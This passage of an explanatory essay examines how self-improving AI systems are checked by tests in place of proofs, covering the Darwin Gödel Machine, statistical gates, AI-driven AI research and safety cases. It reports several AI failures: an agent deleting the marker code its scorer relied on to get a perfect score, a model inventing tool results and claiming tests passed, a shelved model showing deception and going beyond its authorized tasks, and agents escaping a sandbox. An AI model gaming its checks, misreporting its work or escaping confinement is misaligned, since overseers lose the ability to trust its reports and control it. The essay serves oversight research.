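The size limit also rules out most of what people would call a new AI. Distance is defined only between two settings of the same network, so it can't be measured between the old AI and one with more parameters, a different architecture or new tools. A more general proof checker could in principle accept such an AI, but someone would have to find a proof that covers its behavior. The new AI for the water tank would probably be too different to fall within the ball and too complicated for a proof, so the engineers would have to keep it behind the existing gate.

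## What do today's self-improving systems use in place of proof?

Some AI systems already rewrite parts of themselves, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. In both cases, the decision to keep a new version is based on tests rather than a proof that it is safe.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves its own code. The agent is a Python program built around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program, which determines the model's tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

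The original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was worth making. Zhang and colleagues consider this impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests might help one language model and confuse another. Their system tries each change and measures the result:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance, but any agent in the archive may be picked.
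2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the system tests the more promising agents on up to 200 tasks.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. It could now replace part of a file without overwriting the rest, and it made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The changes also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. When only the first agent could make changes, and not its improved successors, progress soon slowed.

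Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. If the system had accepted only improvements, it would have rejected them and might never have found its best agent. The system can tolerate worse agents because they run in a sandbox and every earlier version stays in the archive. An AI that controls a real water tank can't try out a worse controller as freely.

Test scores also depend partly on luck. An agent that solves 40% of tasks on average will often score from 34% to 46% on a sample of 60. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the best agent's apparent gain was probably luck, since the system had picked the top scorer out of many. But most of the gain was real. An agent developed on SWE-bench alone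 still scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

### A perfect score without a solution

Given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result as ordinary text instead of using its tools. It might then report that the software had passed tests the model had never run. Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this.

To detect the problem, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The scoring program looked for these markers and gave a score of up to 2.

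One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried remedies such as deleting made-up tool results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes, without solving the problem. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the scoring program had nothing to find.

The agents could not see the scoring program, and this kind of cheating became more common when Zhang and colleagues let them see it. Hiding the program did not prevent the cheating, because the agents could still change the log that the program relied on. A gate has the same weakness if an AI can alter the sensors or records that the verifier uses. One remedy is to record tool calls outside the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring a part of the system that can evaluate and stop the rest, and that the agent cannot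 modify. This part would be much like a gate.

Requiring a proof would not necessarily have exposed the cheat. If the specification had been "the markers never appear in the model's text", the agent could have met it by removing the markers, and a sound verifier would have accepted a proof that it had. People found the problem by looking at what the agent had changed.

### A gate that also limits flexibility

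An agent can also damage its own ability to learn. Suppose it has ten readings from the tank's inflow sensor, knows whether the valve stuck after each one, and wants a rule to predict when it will stick. A rule based on a polynomial of degree 9 can match any ten results perfectly, even if the valve sticks at random, so a perfect match is no evidence that the rule will work on new readings. An agent that judges itself by how well it fits past data may keep switching to more flexible rules, because each switch will look like an improvement.

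*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that changes itself only when it has a proof that the change immediately increases its utility. Even if every proof is valid, the agent can lose its ability to learn, because the proofs don't cover that ability. The paper calls this the utility–learning tension.

Wang and colleagues measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, this is d + 1. Let G contain every rule that the agent could reach through changes it would approve. They prove that the agent can reliably learn from a limited number of independent examples from any fixed source if and only if G has a finite VC dimension.

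Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough. An agent that uses one fixed rule at a time has no flexibility at any given moment, but it can eventually fit anything if it can switch to any other rule.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a gate with two conditions:

- On a separate set of validation examples, the new version's error must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
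- The new version's rules must belong to a family with a limited VC dimension, which the designers choose before looking at the validation examples.

Here ε is a margin for luck in measurement. With high probability, every rule in the family has a measured error within ε of its true error. The smallest real improvement worth accepting is τ. Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1. If the old version's measured error is 30%, the new version's must be at most 23%. The old version's true error is then at least 27% and the new version's at most 26%, so the change lowers the true error by at least one point.

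This gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the agent starts with a true error of 30% and the best rule in the family has 10%, it can make at most 20 improvements of one point each. Ignoring constant factors, the gate also needs about 110,000 validation examples for a VC dimension of 100 and a margin of 3 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks and didn't limit the flexibility of its agents, which could in principle become any program.

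Even with enough data, the guarantee covers only the average error. A change that makes an agent right more often could also make it open every valve at once in some rare situation, and the gate would accept the change if the average error fell enough.

The gate must also stay as it is, because an agent may gain by weakening the limit on flexibility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit. They say they have not fully solved the problem of protecting the gate. Their guarantee therefore depends on a fixed top level, as the safety of a proof-checking gate does.

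*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this work to safety. People correct an AI's behavior partly by giving it feedback to learn from. If the AI's changes to itself leave it unable to generalize from limited feedback, later corrections may have little effect. An AI that passes every safety test could therefore still become harder to correct.

### From rewriting a program to training a model

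*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, distinguishes between changing a language model and changing the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and control code). The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to reverse than retraining the model. The results of Wang and colleagues apply to both kinds of change, because their theorem concerns only which rules an agent can reach.

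Dependence on outside judgement is an old problem for self-improving systems. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving strategies. Much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive strategies by hand. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, benchmark scores largely replace the user's judgement.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have generally replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. The Huxley Gödel Machine and the Red Queen Gödel Machine go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents. Changing the evaluators may keep the tests from becoming outdated,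 but people then also have to ask whether each new evaluator is as good as the old one, much as they do when they upgrade a verifier.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies retrain whole models, and people still direct the process, but AI does a growing share of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

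The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

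The Rundown AI reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, although the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment.

A later pilot did use random assignment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up a program is an especially convenient task for AI because anyone can time the result.

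Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Owen concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research as a whole (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

Progress may depend on how well AI can judge whether a measured gain is real. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes between predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large one, which researchers can test, and recognizing whether the gain reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to test. In its model, AI outperforms the top human experts by June 2027 if both abilities improve equally fast, and by February 2029 if the second improves one-sixth as fast as the first. These dates depend on uncertain assumptions, but the agent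 that removed its markers shows why the distinction matters, because it did score 2 even though the score was no longer meaningful.

### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

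OpenAI gave up a planned release of a major product because of the tests, which is good evidence that the tests can find serious faults and that the company sometimes acts on them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards at each stage. The company confines models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse before a public release.

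Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, just as many failed attacks on a program prove less about its security than one successful attack. A pass is weaker evidence still if it follows repeated attempts. Suppose a set of tests catches a certain fault nine times out of ten. If a company keeps making small changes that leave the fault in place and retests the model after each one, the model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Companies can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the final version and by finding out why a model failed before they retrain it.

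On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

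A safety case is the closest thing in this practice to a certificate. It can include proofs, test results and expert opinion, so it can cover many matters nobody knows how to formalize. But no small program can check whether the whole argument is right, so someone has to judge it.

### Can AI judge safety research?

As AI produces more research, companies will also want AI to help judge it. This is already happening to some extent. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. The estimate is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

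In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models can judge proposals for safety research. Each model had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so even the best model's result is only moderate evidence that it did better than chance.

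Sarah Wang repeated the test on three newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. They did no better, with two scoring near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little, but the results don't show this kind of judgement improving as models become more capable in other ways. Some of the experts' labels could also be wrong, since people agree with them only about three-quarters of the time.

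Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If 101 judges were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of one model are likely to share most of their errors. If each copy is right less than half the time, a majority vote can make the result worse.

A gate that relied on such judgements would lose the main advantage of checking proofs, which is that the checker can be far less capable than the AI it checks. An AI that judges a proposal on its merits has to understand the proposal well enough to notice what is wrong with it. The proposer can also mislead the judge by presenting only favorable evidence, a risk Yudkowsky warned of for agents that rely on probabilities. And if a company replaces the judge with a newer model, it needs a way to tell whether the new judge is better, because the TASTE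 results suggest that it can't assume so.

AI judges can still be useful. They can look for faults in a proposal and leave the decision to people, who can often confirm a fault once someone has pointed it out. For example, people can check a counterexample that an AI finds, but they have nothing to check if it only says "this looks safe."

### Are tests and human review enough for now?

There is a reasonable case that these substitutes for proof are good enough. Tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and people noticed when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, so they are not yet designing successors on their own. People decide which models to train and release, and can withdraw one that behaves badly. Waiting for a proof of safety would mean giving up useful systems, since nobody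 knows how to write a full specification for a general-purpose AI, let alone prove that a large language model meets it.

But this case depends on people being able to understand and correct what AI does. It doesn't explain why they should trust a successor in untested situations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that had passed the company's tests. One generation of AI can already influence the design of the next, as Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, securing and monitoring them will matter much more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is worried enough about the pace to hope that the industry slows down. Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety rules.

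Tests and review may therefore be adequate for today's systems even though they don't solve the original problem of trusting a successor. How long they remain adequate depends partly on how much work people can review. In October, after an elevenfold increase, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have about 84 minutes for each of those workdays, and less than eight minutes after another elevenfold increase.
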